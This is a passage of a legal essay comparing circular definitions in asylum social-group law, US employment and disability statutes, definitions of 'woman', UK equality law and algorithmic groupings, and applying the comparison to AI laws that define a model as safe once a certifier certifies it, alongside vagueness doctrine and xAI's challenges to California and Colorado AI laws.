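The Board uses a similar example, in which a government begins to persecute former employees of the country's attorney general. Christen and Bress both accept these examples but disagree about an applicant who describes his group as "left-handed people who have been persecuted". Christen would disregard the unnecessary words. Bress would reject the group, even though the man could have succeeded with a shorter description.

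Past persecution can even be the shared characteristic, as long as the applicant now fears a different harm. For example, villagers might attack women who have escaped from traffickers because they consider the women disgraced. The traffickers' crimes define the group, and the women belonged to it before any villager attacked them, so their membership can explain the attacks without circularity.

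### Is this really a question of motive?

Besides belonging to a social group, an applicant has to prove that her membership was "at least one central reason" for the persecution. Lawyers call this the *nexus* requirement. Critics of the circularity rule argue that circular claims fail this requirement anyway, so there is no need to reject the group first. In a 2020 case about Dominican women, the First Circuit saw "no logic or reason" for saying that abuse can't both help define a group and count as the persecution.

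Bress gives the government's answer. He thinks that if an applicant could claim that a gang harmed him because he belonged to the group "Guatemalan men who are harmed by gangs", the group's definition would prove the gang's motive, which he is supposed to prove himself.

This answer gets the logic wrong. Suppose a gang robs a Guatemalan man for his phone. If this is his first encounter with a gang, he becomes one of the "Guatemalan men who are harmed by gangs" only through the robbery. His membership in that group therefore can't have been the gang's reason for robbing him, and a judge who asks about motive should reject the claim.

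Asylum law has other limits besides the definition of the group. In April, the Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled against a woman who had proposed the groups "Mexican women" and "Mexican women who are leaving abusive relationships". It held that she had not shown a connection between the harm and either group, relying partly on her own testimony about the threats. NIPNLG's *Amicus Brief Family Particular Social Group* (2026), which supports an asylum claim based on family membership, makes the same general point on its contents page.

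Motive can itself be hard to prove. The immigration judge in Espinoza-Ochoa's case thought the gang wanted money and revenge. Rikelman replied that persecutors can have more than one central reason, and that this gang had kept threatening the farmer's family even after he abandoned the farm. This dispute was about evidence, and removing three words from the description of his group wouldn't have settled it.

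The government has a better argument about procedure. Applicants must tell the immigration judge exactly how they define their group, so that the government can respond and the judge can establish the relevant facts. The Board won't consider a reworded group on appeal. Bress fears that courts in effect rewrite a description when they ignore part of it. But this mainly supports settling the wording early, for instance by having the immigration judge ask what the applicant means. The Board's precedent already tells judges to seek clarification when a group is unclear.

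### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew *A-B-* in 2021, pending new regulations that never appeared. In *Matter of S-S-F-M-* (2 September 2025), Attorney General Pamela Bondi restored it as the "best reading" of the statute and overruled *A-R-C-G-* again. She didn't discuss circularity directly. She wrote that whether a group qualifies is a "fact-based inquiry", a phrase both sides can quote.

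On 8 May 2026, the Board applied the restored rule strictly in *Matter of V-A-B-* (Hunsucker, 2026). It reversed an immigration judge's grant of protection to a Mexican mother of seven whose group was "married Mexican women who are unable to leave their relationship". Judge Hunsucker, writing for the Board, held that the group lacked particularity and was circular, since harm or threats had created the inability to leave. His one paragraph on circularity doesn't examine what had kept this woman in her marriage. He also gave other reasons for the reversal, including that the Mexican government could protect her.

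An appeals court doesn't have to follow *V-A-B-*. Before 2024, the Board could override a court's interpretation of an ambiguous immigration statute, but the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to such agency interpretations in *Loper Bright*. According to *Analysis of the State of the Law in the Ninth Circuit*, by the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (CGRS), the Board's interpretation now prevails only where the regional court agrees with it or hasn't ruled. CGRS supports asylum seekers and filed a brief in *Diaz-Reynoso*, but it cites two appeals courts that have recognised the change.

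The rule therefore depends on where an applicant's case is heard. Floyd counted six other circuits, including the First and the Ninth, that forbid the Board from calling a group circular without examining the facts. His own decision is less secure than it looks. He set aside an earlier, stricter Fourth Circuit ruling partly because *A-B-* was no longer in force, and Bondi restored *A-B-* four weeks later.

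*Loper Bright* leaves strict precedents in place as well as lenient ones. In *Garcia-Manzanares v. Bondi*, decided in January 2026, a Salvadoran woman argued that *Loper Bright* meant the Fifth Circuit no longer had to follow its earlier rulings on women unable to leave their relationships. The court disagreed and rejected the group she proposed.

Two months later, in *Perez v. Bondi* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a woman whose proposed group explicitly mentioned harm, "women abused by significant others, husband or boyfriend". The court held that the Board had wrongly dismissed the group as circular. It also found that the evidence compelled the conclusion that Peruvian society recognises such women as a group, because Peru has laws against domestic violence and runs centres for its victims. The Board must now decide whether the group qualifies and whether her former boyfriend abused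 her because she belonged to it. The decision isn't binding precedent, but it shows that *Diaz-Reynoso* still applied after *A-B-* was reinstated.

Even lenient courts reject many of these groups. In February 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman who claimed to belong to the group "women who are unable to leave their relationship", because she had left her partner several times and married someone else. In *Rojas-Toledo v. Bondi*, the Second Circuit held that the group "victims of domestic violence who were unsuccessful in seeking police assistance" was circular. That group might well fail Christen's test too, because its members are defined only by the violence and their failure to get help.

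An applicant can propose several groups, so she can try to avoid the circularity rule by including one that doesn't mention harm. The Board has made this difficult for women fleeing domestic violence. In *Matter of K-E-S-G-* (2025), as CGRS recounts, the Board held that "Salvadoran women" was too broad a group, and that groups defined only by sex and nationality lack narrowing features. A woman who leaves out the abuse therefore risks proposing a group that is too broad, but if she adds that she can't leave her husband, the group is circular under *V-A-B-*. The Ninth Circuit has rejected both positions, holding that women in a particular country can form a social group and that mentioning the abuse doesn't disqualify one.

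## Other protected categories, and how they compare with safety definitions

Asylum judges try to keep circularly defined groups out of the law, but Congress has written a circular definition into several employment statutes. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 defined "employee", in relevant part, as "any employee". Later statutes on pensions and disability define an employee as an individual employed by an employer. Courts can still apply these statutes by borrowing a meaning from older law. Whether they could do the same for "safe" depends on the kind of circularity in the definition, and there are several kinds to compare in the law on disability, sex and algorithms.

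### Who is an employee?

Robert Darden sold insurance exclusively for Nationwide from 1962 to 1980. The company enrolled him in a retirement scheme under which he would lose his benefits if he sold policies for its competitors within 25 miles and within a year of leaving. A month after Nationwide ended the relationship, he was selling competitors' policies from his old office. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) might have saved his pension, but only if he had been Nationwide's "employee", which the Act defines as "any individual employed by an employer". The Act's definition of "employer" doesn't help. Hinshaw's *Who is an employee and who is an independent contractor*, a law firm's note, paraphrases it as someone acting as an employer or in the interest of one.

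In *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992), which FindLaw reproduces, a unanimous US Supreme Court called the definition of "employee" completely circular and said that it explained nothing. The Court then presumed that when Congress uses the word without explaining it, Congress means the relationship of master and servant in the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case. The main consideration there is the hiring party's right to control how the worker does the job. The Court listed twelve others:

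- the skill the work requires, where it takes place, how long the relationship lasts, whether the work is part of the hiring party's regular business, and whether that party is in business at all;
- who supplies the tools, who decides the hours, who hires and pays any assistants, and whether the hiring party can assign extra projects;
- the method of payment, the provision of employee benefits, and the tax treatment of the worker.

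No single factor decides the matter. Two of them, benefits and tax treatment, are slightly circular because they partly reflect how the company has already classified the worker. A company that calls its cleaners contractors and gives them no benefits creates evidence that they are contractors. It is harder for the company to disguise who owns the cleaning equipment and sets the shifts.

The Court also found the lower court's test circular. That test asked, among other things, whether Darden reasonably expected a pension. His contract warned him that he could lose it, but the lower court ignored the warning because ERISA was meant to outlaw such conditions. But ERISA protects only employees, so the lower court had assumed that Darden was an employee in order to show that he was one. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision under the common-law test.

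Eleven years later the same definition came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates, P. C. v. Wells* (2003). Deborah Wells, a bookkeeper at an Oregon medical clinic, sued the clinic under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) after it dismissed her. The ADA covers only firms with at least 15 employees for 20 weeks of the year. The clinic had at least 14, not counting the four doctors who owned it and sat on its board. If the doctors were employees too, her suit could go ahead.

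The clinic wanted the Court to ask whether the doctors were really partners. Justice Stevens replied that this begged the question, since some partnerships have hundreds of members and a few of them control the rest, who may well be employees. He went back to control and adopted six factors from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the Act:

1. whether the organisation can hire or fire the person or set the rules of the person's work;
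2. how far it supervises the work;
3. whether the person reports to someone higher up;
4. how far the person can influence the organisation;
5. whether the written contracts show that both sides intended the person to be an employee;
6. whether the person shares in profits, losses and liabilities.

The doctors appeared to control the clinic and share its profits, which suggested that they were not employees, but the Court sent the case back for more evidence. Justice Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that the same doctors called themselves employees under ERISA, which defines the word almost identically, and had formed a corporation mainly to qualify. If one of them had sold his share and stayed on as staff, the ADA would have covered the clinic, even with the same number of people working there. The bookkeeper stood to lose from the doctors' classification, although nobody disputed that she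 was an employee herself.

Common law can thus supply the meaning that a circular definition lacks, but someone still has to choose which part of the common law to use, and that choice benefits some people and harms others. Judges have learned to be cautious here because Congress amended older statutes after the Court read "employee" more broadly to suit the statutes' purposes.

### Protected because of someone else's belief

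Suppose a manager dismisses a healthy warehouse worker because he wrongly thinks she has epilepsy. The ADA protects her because its definition of disability includes "being regarded as having" an impairment. In 1999 the Supreme Court interpreted this rule to require that the employer also believe the impairment substantially limited the worker's life. Congress removed that requirement in 2008. The rule doesn't cover impairments that are minor and last six months or less. It also gives the worker no right to adjustments such as a different chair or shift, which a healthy person wouldn't need.

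The discriminating manager's belief helps put the worker in the protected category, much as King Charles's belief made an animal a cow in the earlier example. But the manager's belief is about epilepsy, whereas the King's was about cows, the thing being defined. Doctors can explain what epilepsy is without mentioning the ADA, and a court can use the manager's emails to find out what he believed. A rule that protected anyone "whom an employer regards as disabled under this Act" would be much worse, since the manager may never have heard of the Act.

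The wording does look circular. The worker must show that she suffered "an action prohibited under this chapter" because of the perceived impairment, and the chapter prohibits discrimination on the basis of disability. So whether she counts as disabled seems to depend on whether her dismissal was unlawful, which in turn depends on whether she counts as disabled. The EEOC's regulations avoid this problem by listing the kinds of action that count, including refusal to hire, demotion, dismissal and harassment. A court can therefore establish that the manager dismissed her, and why, before it decides whether he broke the law.

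This category also contains nobody until an employer has mistreated someone. In asylum law, that circularity disqualifies a group, because membership has to explain why the persecutor harmed the asylum seeker. It isn't a problem under the ADA, where the manager's belief about epilepsy explains the dismissal and membership only entitles the worker to sue.

### What does it mean to identify as a woman?

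The best-known charge of circularity in current politics is against the definition of a woman as anyone who identifies as a woman. Replacing "a woman" with its definition gives "anyone who identifies as anyone who identifies as a woman", and further substitution never removes the word. An outsider can still apply the definition by asking people. The stronger complaint is that someone who says she identifies as a woman is telling us something that matters to her, and the definition can't explain what. She is in the same position as a certifier who must decide whether to certify a model *as safe* when "safe" means only "certified".

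Some philosophers accept that the definition is circular but see no harm in it, because they read it as a rule about how to treat people. Talia Bettcher argues that people have ethical authority over statements about their own gender, and that others should therefore defer to them. Similarly, the rule "call people by the name they give you" works well without a theory of names. Their argument is a good defence of a social practice, but it relies on a meaning of "woman" that it does not supply, and it does not settle what a legislature should do when other people also have a stake in who belongs to the category.

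Other philosophers say what a gender identity consists of. In *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016), Katharine Jenkins compares it to an internal map. A person has a female gender identity if her map has formed to guide someone society classes as a woman through the situations such people typically face. A woman who never shaves her legs may still feel that she is expected to. On this account, "woman" can mean either an identity or a social category, so the chain of definitions can end as long as the category is defined without mentioning identity.

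Sally Haslanger had already offered such a definition in *Gender and Race* (2000). Slightly simplified, it defines a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates, economically, politically, legally or socially, because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Haslanger wanted a concept that would help people identify and fight an injustice, not one that captured what English speakers usually mean by "woman". Her definition isn't circular, because it relies on the biological word "female" and on facts about how people treat one another.

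But Haslanger's definition of women resembles an asylum group defined by persecution, because it builds the harm into the category. If women are by definition subordinated, then "society subordinates them because they are women" seems to explain nothing. Haslanger can reply that society subordinates them because of how others read their bodies. Judge Christen's method in the asylum cases gives the same result. If we remove subordination from the definition, we still have a recognisable group, the people whom others take to be female.

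The main objection to Haslanger's definition is that it puts the boundary in the wrong place. A queen whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman, and Jenkins points out that a trans woman whom others always see as a man would not be one either. A just society would have no women. Haslanger accepts this and even hopes for it, since she expects there would still be females. Jenkins responds by keeping Haslanger's definition for women as a class, adding her own for women as an identity, and giving the two equal standing. Her opponents can fairly say that this gives up on a single definition. They may also doubt that every woman has the map Jenkins's definition requires, since many report no particular sense of gender.

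The leading alternative is that women are adult human females. In *Gender Muddle* (2021), the philosopher Alex Byrne defends his arguments for this view against Robin Dembroff's criticisms. The view matches the dictionary definition, and one would expect a language to have a common word for such a conspicuous category. It also isn't circular, because biologists can explain "female" for any species without using the word "woman". But a critic can accept all this and still think the definition is incomplete. "Mother" has a biological meaning too, and most people also apply it to women who adopt. The circularity charge defeats one short slogan, but it doesn't decide between Byrne's view and a developed account such as Jenkins's, since neither is circular.

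### Biological or certificated sex

British judges have recently had to choose between two meanings of "sex", neither based on self-identification. The Equality Act 2010, which protects people in Great Britain from discrimination, defines a woman as "a female of any age" but doesn't define "female". The Gender Recognition Act 2004 allows a trans person to obtain a gender recognition certificate. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), an adult applicant must provide evidence that they have gender dysphoria, have lived in the acquired gender for two years, and intend to do so until death. If the acquired gender is female, the 2004 Act provides that "the person's sex becomes that of a woman" for all purposes, subject to exceptions in that Act or other legislation.

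The dispute began with a Scottish law that aimed to make women half of the non-executive members of public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted trans women with a gender recognition certificate towards that half, and For Women Scotland, a campaign group, challenged the guidance.

The government's case was strong. The words "for all purposes" are about as broad as a legislature can write. Parliament knew of the 2004 Act when it passed the Equality Act, which mentions the 2004 Act in its provisions on marriage. No section of the Equality Act provides that a certificate has no effect on the meaning of "sex". Two Scottish courts agreed with the government.

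In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously disagreed. They held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, that is, sex at birth. Their best argument came from the Act's protection of a "woman" from unfavourable treatment because of "a pregnancy of hers". On the government's reading, a trans man with a certificate would be legally male, so this protection would not cover him if he became pregnant. The appeal court in Scotland had avoided that result by reading "woman" biologically in the pregnancy provisions and in the wider sense elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected this because people must be able to rely on a defined word having the same meaning throughout an Act.

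The judges added that a certificate is confidential, so an employer or a shop could not tell who belonged to which group. By June 2024 only 8,464 people had obtained one, while officials estimated that there were about 96,000 trans people in England and Wales.

The court held that trans people keep substantial protection. Gender reassignment is a protected characteristic in its own right. British law also covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief, much like the American rule about perceived impairments. If a sales manager takes a trans applicant for a biological woman and for that reason gives the job to a man who did worse at interview, the applicant can claim sex discrimination without revealing anything about her birth. In an earlier case, the rule protected a woman whom a police force had wrongly perceived as disabled.

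The judges said it wasn't their role to settle the public argument about what a woman is. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to the Act. "Sex at birth" refers to a fact that existed before anyone applied the Act. A certificate depends on evidence that the 2004 Act specifies, so an official could issue one by mistake. As Mr Justice Swift pointed out in the High Court's *Good Law Project Limited v Commissioner for Equality and Human Rights* (2026), the Act defines gender reassignment by a process of changing attributes of sex, not by self-identification.

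Swift was ruling on guidance that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, had published nine days after the Supreme Court's decision. Employers had relied on it to tell two trans people and one intersex woman to stop using certain lavatories. He dismissed their challenge, and the claimants planned to seek permission to appeal, according to 11KBW's *Judgment handed down on EHRC Interim Update*. Both sides welcomed parts of the judgment. The EHRC emphasised in its *Comment on judicial review brought by Good Law Project* (2026) that the guidance had been lawful. The campaigners at the Good Law Project, in *High Court rules on lawfulness of the EHRC's interim guidance* (2026), read the judgment as allowing services to admit trans women to women's facilities.

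The regulator's full code of practice came into force on 5 August 2026. Scottish Legal News' *EHRC code on single-sex spaces comes into force across Britain* reports that trans groups called it unworkable and campaigners for sex-based rights called it practical. Mondaq's *The New EHRC Code Of Practice For Service Providers* (2026) notes that the code, unlike Swift's judgment, doesn't seem to contemplate trans-inclusive services. A provider that admits trans women to a women's service would probably lose the exception that lets it exclude men.

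The code also reveals a weakness in the court's argument about confidentiality. When the government published the code in May, LabourList's *EHRC publishes draft updated code of practice on Equality Act 2010* (2026) reported the code's advice that no single document proves a person's sex for the Act's purposes. The code also advises that asking people their sex is unlikely to be practical or appropriate at facilities such as toilets, according to LBC's *Biological sex determines use of toilets and changing rooms, equalities watchdog says*. So a café owner can't check biological sex at the door any more easily than she could check for a certificate. The argument works better for organisations that plan for whole groups, such as an insurer estimating risks or an employer writing a maternity policy, because they don't need to know any individual's sex.

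### Groups that exist only because a computer made them

Discrimination law mostly protects groups that people already recognise. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that it should also protect some groups that algorithms create. Software that decides who gets a loan or sees an advertisement may sort people into dog owners, sad teenagers or video gamers. It may also use groups that have no name, such as people who scroll quickly and use a certain browser. Wachter finds that neither European nor North American law protects such groups unless they match a protected characteristic such as race.

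Her argument adapts an idea from the asylum cases, that the law should protect traits people can't change. If a lender's software puts a woman in "cluster 17", she could in principle leave the cluster by scrolling more slowly. But she doesn't know the cluster exists and can't find out the rule, and even if she did, it might have changed by then. Wachter traces this artificial immutability to five sources: opacity, vagueness, instability, the involuntary and invisible way people join the group, and the lack of a social concept that matches the group.

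The software's own sorting defines the group "people whom the software puts in cluster 17", so the software can't be wrong about who belongs. But the applicant's membership can explain the lender's refusal, because the software assigns her to the cluster before the lender turns her down. The definition therefore avoids the circularity of "men harmed by gangs". She would have more trouble with the asylum courts' requirement that society perceive the group, since nobody perceives cluster 17, possibly not even the lender's own staff. Wachter treats that as part of the harm, because people can't organise, or even complain, over a trait that nobody has a word for.

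Wachter's five sources limit which groups the law would protect. Without a limit, the law would protect everyone from every automated decision, since every such decision creates groups. An insurer that charges more for speeding convictions also sorts people, but drivers know the rule and can avoid the convictions, so the law would not protect them. Judges would have to decide how opaque or unstable a criterion must be, which makes the proposal vague in places but not circular.

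The lender's choice of label matters more. Calling the people in cluster 17 "unreliable borrowers" makes a claim about the world that repayment records could disprove. A certifier who goes from calling a system "certified" to calling it "safe" also makes a claim that evidence could disprove.

### What the circle does in each case

| Definition | Effect of the circularity | Who tends to gain | What could fill the gap |
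|---|---|---|---|
| An employee is an individual employed by an employer | Leaves the decision to judges | Whichever side the judges' test favours | The common law on masters and servants |
| A social group consists of the people someone persecuted | Admits every victim, or nobody if judges reject the group | Applicants, or the government | Evidence of how the society sees the group |
| A woman is anyone who identifies as a woman | Leaves the decision to each person | People whose own account others would dispute | A social or biological account of women |
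| A model is safe if a certifier certifies it | Leaves the decision to the certifier | The developer, once it has a certificate | Negligence and product liability law |

The "employee" definition is the least informative of the four, but it has caused less trouble than one might expect. It gives nobody the power to decide who is an employee, so a court that finds it useless can look elsewhere for a meaning. A judge applying a definition of safety by certificate would have no such gap to fill, because under the statute the certifier's decision settles whether each model is safe.

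The March 2025 draft of SB 813, California's bill on private certifiers, had this fault in its most important provision, which gave a defence against most injury claims if a certifier had certified the model. If we apply Christen's method for asylum groups and cross out the certificate, only "a model" remains, and that describes all of them. Elsewhere, the draft told certifiers to certify developers that had exercised "heightened care". Crossing out the certificate there leaves "developers that exercised heightened care", a group that judges in negligence cases could recognise. The drafters could have made the defence depend on that care, with the certificate as evidence of it.

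Judge Bress's stricter test would reject any definition that mentions the certificate. It rules out the same defence, but it would also rule out a harmless one, such as a defence for a developer that took heightened care *and* held a certificate. Christen's test therefore seems more useful for safety laws.

Asylum law also requires that the persecutor harmed the applicant because she belonged to the group. Similarly, a certifier should certify a model because it is safe. If "safe" means "certified", the model's safety can't have been the certifier's reason, just as a gang can't have robbed a man because he belonged to the group "men harmed by gangs".

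The AI Act's "systemic risk" does better on these tests. Its definition refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but without that reference it still describes large-scale harm to such things as public health and security. Even Bress would have no objection, because the definition never mentions itself or the Commission's decision. It has more difficulty with the oldest requirement for a social group, a characteristic that members can't change or shouldn't have to. A model can lose its high-impact capabilities, as the Act defines them, without changing itself, because a competitor has released a better one. The definition would also have trouble with the requirement of clear boundaries if the Act didn't set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

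Courts might borrow a meaning for "safe" from negligence or product liability law, as they did for "employee" from the law of masters and servants. Negligence depends on whether a developer took reasonable care, and product liability on whether a product was defective. Judges have applied both to machines for generations, but usually after someone has been hurt, whereas a rule about which models a company may release has to be applied beforehand. Neither body of law has a set of considerations for AI models comparable to the thirteen in *Darden*. The March draft of SB 813 would also have shut out negligence law, the best candidate. Courts would have even less to borrow for "aligned", which has no legal history.

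*For Women Scotland* suggests another way to fill the gap. The judges had to decide whether a word in one statute referred to an underlying fact or to a status that a certificate confers under another statute. They asked which reading would make the surrounding provisions workable. A judge could treat "safe" the same way. If a statute requires hospitals to use only "safe" models and elsewhere requires them to report patients' injuries, she could reasonably infer that the legislature cared about injuries and not just certification. She could hardly infer this if the statute expressly defined "safe" as "certified".

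### Where the comparison breaks down

People's recognition can be part of what makes someone a member of a category, and where it is, a definition that refers to recognition is accurate. When a manager dismisses a worker because he believes she has epilepsy, his belief is part of what makes her "regarded as" impaired. A registrar makes two people married. A society that starts treating left-handed men as a group turns them into one. On some views of gender, how others treat a person or how she understands herself is part of what makes her a woman. Byrne's supporters reject those views, but even they can accept that a law may create a legal sex for some purposes, as the UK Supreme Court accepted for marriage.

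By contrast, certification doesn't change a model's capacity to cause harm. A chatbot that can give working instructions for a nerve agent can do so with or without a certificate. Certification does affect how much harm follows, but it often increases it. A hospital that trusts the certificate may use the model with more patients and have fewer nurses check its advice.

The case for deferring to someone's own account is also much weaker for companies. A person who describes her gender knows more about her own life than anyone else does, even if others dispute what legal effect her account should have. A developer also knows more about its model than outsiders do, but when it calls the model safe, it is describing a danger to other people, and it earns money if they believe it.

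The contrast is less sharp when the question is whether a risk is *acceptable*, since that depends partly on what people accept. If a town's residents know the odds and are content to share their streets with driverless cars, their attitude is part of what makes the risk acceptable. But the attitude must belong to the people exposed to the risk, and a certifier's willingness to accept it doesn't by itself show that they would. Asylum law similarly requires that the surrounding society, not just the persecutor, see the victims as a group.

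## What courts and regulators do with a circular or empty standard

Judges can rarely send a bad definition back to its drafters. By the time a case reaches court, somebody has lost a job or been hurt, and the judge has to decide it with the words in the statute. She can take a meaning from older law, infer one from the statute's purpose, defer to an agency, or strike the provision down. Some provisions also remain law without anyone enforcing them.

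### Supplying a meaning

In *Darden*, the standard example of borrowing, the Supreme Court took the meaning of "employee" from the common law. Reading a word by its statute's purpose is riskier. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), an earlier case about the same word, Los Angeles newspaper publishers refused to bargain with the people who sold their papers on the street, claiming that they weren't employees. The Supreme Court declined to apply the common-law test. Congress had passed the National Labor Relations Act to reduce industrial conflict caused by unequal bargaining power, so the Court read "employee" to cover workers who faced that imbalance and upheld the labour board's finding that the sellers qualified. Congress disagreed and excluded independent contractors from the Act in 1947.

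A court could read "safe" in the same way, but a law's purpose often doesn't settle how far to pursue it. If a legislature passes a law to prevent deaths from AI medical advice, a judge can infer that deaths matter but not whether one death per million consultations is too many.

An agency can choose that number, and courts often let it. Even in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to regulate as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge would then ask whether the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but would not substitute a different number. This discretion helps the public only if the agency chooses a number or something equally definite.

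### A crash dummy with an unspecified neck

In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit both deferred to the regulator and struck down part of its safety standard. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which governed the case, defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. This definition is about as open as those in engineering standards, but the Act also requires every safety standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety, and to be "stated in objective terms".

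The federal road-safety agency amended its Standard 208 to require protection that worked without any action by the driver or passengers, which in practice meant airbags. For most of the tests, the carmaker crashed a car with a dummy inside, for example into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. The car passed if readings from instruments in the dummy stayed below certain limits.

Several carmakers argued that the agency should have promoted seat belts instead. They had good evidence, including a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents in which nobody wearing a lap belt and shoulder harness died at speeds below 60 miles per hour. But only 1 to 5 percent of Americans used the combination. The court deferred to the agency on this question because Congress had given it the job of weighing such evidence.

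The court did not defer to the regulator on the crash-test dummy. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces recorded in the head. It also gave manufacturers too much latitude in how they built the chest and head. If two laboratories each built a dummy that met the specification and crashed identical cars, one car could pass and the other fail.

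The court held that an objective test must meet these conditions:

- It produces identical results when someone exactly duplicates the test conditions.
- A rational procedure can decisively demonstrate whether the product complies.
- Compliance depends on the readings of measuring instruments and not on people's opinions.

The agency admitted that its specification was incomplete. It assured the carmakers that it would not hold a failed agency test against a manufacturer whose own properly conducted tests showed a pass, if it concluded that a difference between dummies had caused the discrepancy. The court called this assurance "illusory", since the agency would judge both whether the manufacturer had tested properly and why the results differed. In disputed cases, a car would have complied if the agency was satisfied that it did, which is close to status by certificate.

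The court struck down the dummy specification, left the rest of the standard in place, and delayed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after the agency issued a better specification. In 1973 the agency created a new part of the federal regulations for dummy specifications, as Rhule recounts in a later paper on crash dummies.

Judge Miller dissented from this part of the decision. He thought the Act required only the safety standard itself, meaning the limits on injury, to be objective, and that the majority had defined "objective" too broadly. He also feared the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives. Airbags didn't become compulsory in all new American cars until the late 1990s, though later political and legal battles caused most of the delay.

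Objectivity matters so much here because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. A carmaker that signs a false certificate faces substantial penalties, so it needs to know before selling a car whether the agency's test will give the same result as its own. The public also benefits, because the agency can buy a car, crash it and prove the certificate wrong without having approved the model beforehand. Companies can therefore certify their own products against a definite standard, provided that someone else specifies the test. Under California's SB 53, AI developers largely write the test themselves.

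The decision has two limits as a model for AI. The court did not decide whether the dummy predicted injuries to people well, so a test might be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The requirement for objective terms also came from the 1966 Act, and SB 53 has no such provision, so a court could not hold a developer's framework to the same standard.

### When a law is too vague to enforce

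The carmakers had also argued that Standard 208 was unconstitutionally vague, but the court didn't need to decide that. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it guides officials so little that they can enforce it however they like.

Courts demand more precision from criminal laws than from civil ones, because a person who guesses wrong about a criminal law may go to prison. They also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local rule requiring shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that economic regulation often covers a narrower subject, that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act, and that they may be able to ask the regulator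 what a rule means. Courts are stricter when a law threatens free speech.

Courts can find even a rule for businesses too vague to enforce. In 1919 Congress prohibited "unjust or unreasonable" charges for necessities such as sugar. The Supreme Court struck this down as a criminal law in 1921, and in *A.B. Small v. American Sugar Refining* (1925) it did the same in a civil dispute. A wholesaler had refused to accept sugar it had agreed to buy, arguing that the contract price was illegally high. The Court rejected this argument because the law was "so vague and indefinite as really to be no rule or standard at all".

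But courts usually uphold standards that use "reasonable" or similar words, because the surrounding facts give judges something to compare with. In *United States v. National Dairy* (1963), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices" to destroy a competitor. Prosecutors had accused the dairy of selling below cost to do this, and a court can establish both the dairy's costs and its purpose.

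In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a serious potential risk of injury. Judges had to apply the clause to an imaginary "ordinary" version of each crime, rather than to what the defendant had done. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply "a qualitative standard such as 'substantial risk' to real-world conduct". By that reasoning, New York's original ban on deploying a model that creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" would probably have survived a similar challenge, because a judge could have considered a particular model, what its developer knew, and what precautions were available.

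The vagueness doctrine is poorly suited to challenging a circular definition. "A model is safe if a certifier certifies it" isn't vague to a developer, which knows it needs a certificate. A patient harmed by a certified model usually can't challenge the definition as vague either, because the doctrine protects people whom the law punishes or restrains.

The most likely challenger is a developer that a certifier has turned away without giving reasons. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), a San Francisco ordinance required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get the supervisors' consent, but set no criteria for granting it. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved 80 who were not Chinese. The Supreme Court ruled for the laundryman who challenged the ordinance, but it relied heavily on that pattern of discrimination. A developer would have a harder case against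 a certifier that was unpredictable but did not discriminate.

### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has brought vagueness claims against AI laws in two states. It sued California on 29 December 2025 over Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Besides vagueness, it claimed that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation, as AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* records.

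On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he thought xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but to get a preliminary injunction it had to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

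The other suit, filed on 9 April 2026, concerned Colorado's SB 24-205. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that the law mainly requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the law did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and xAI claimed that the law's "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*.

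Most of xAI's argument looks weak. The law defines a high-risk system as one that makes, or is "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision, and courts have used "substantial factor" for generations to decide who caused an injury. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence. "Historical discrimination" has less case law behind it, so xAI may have had a better argument about that term.

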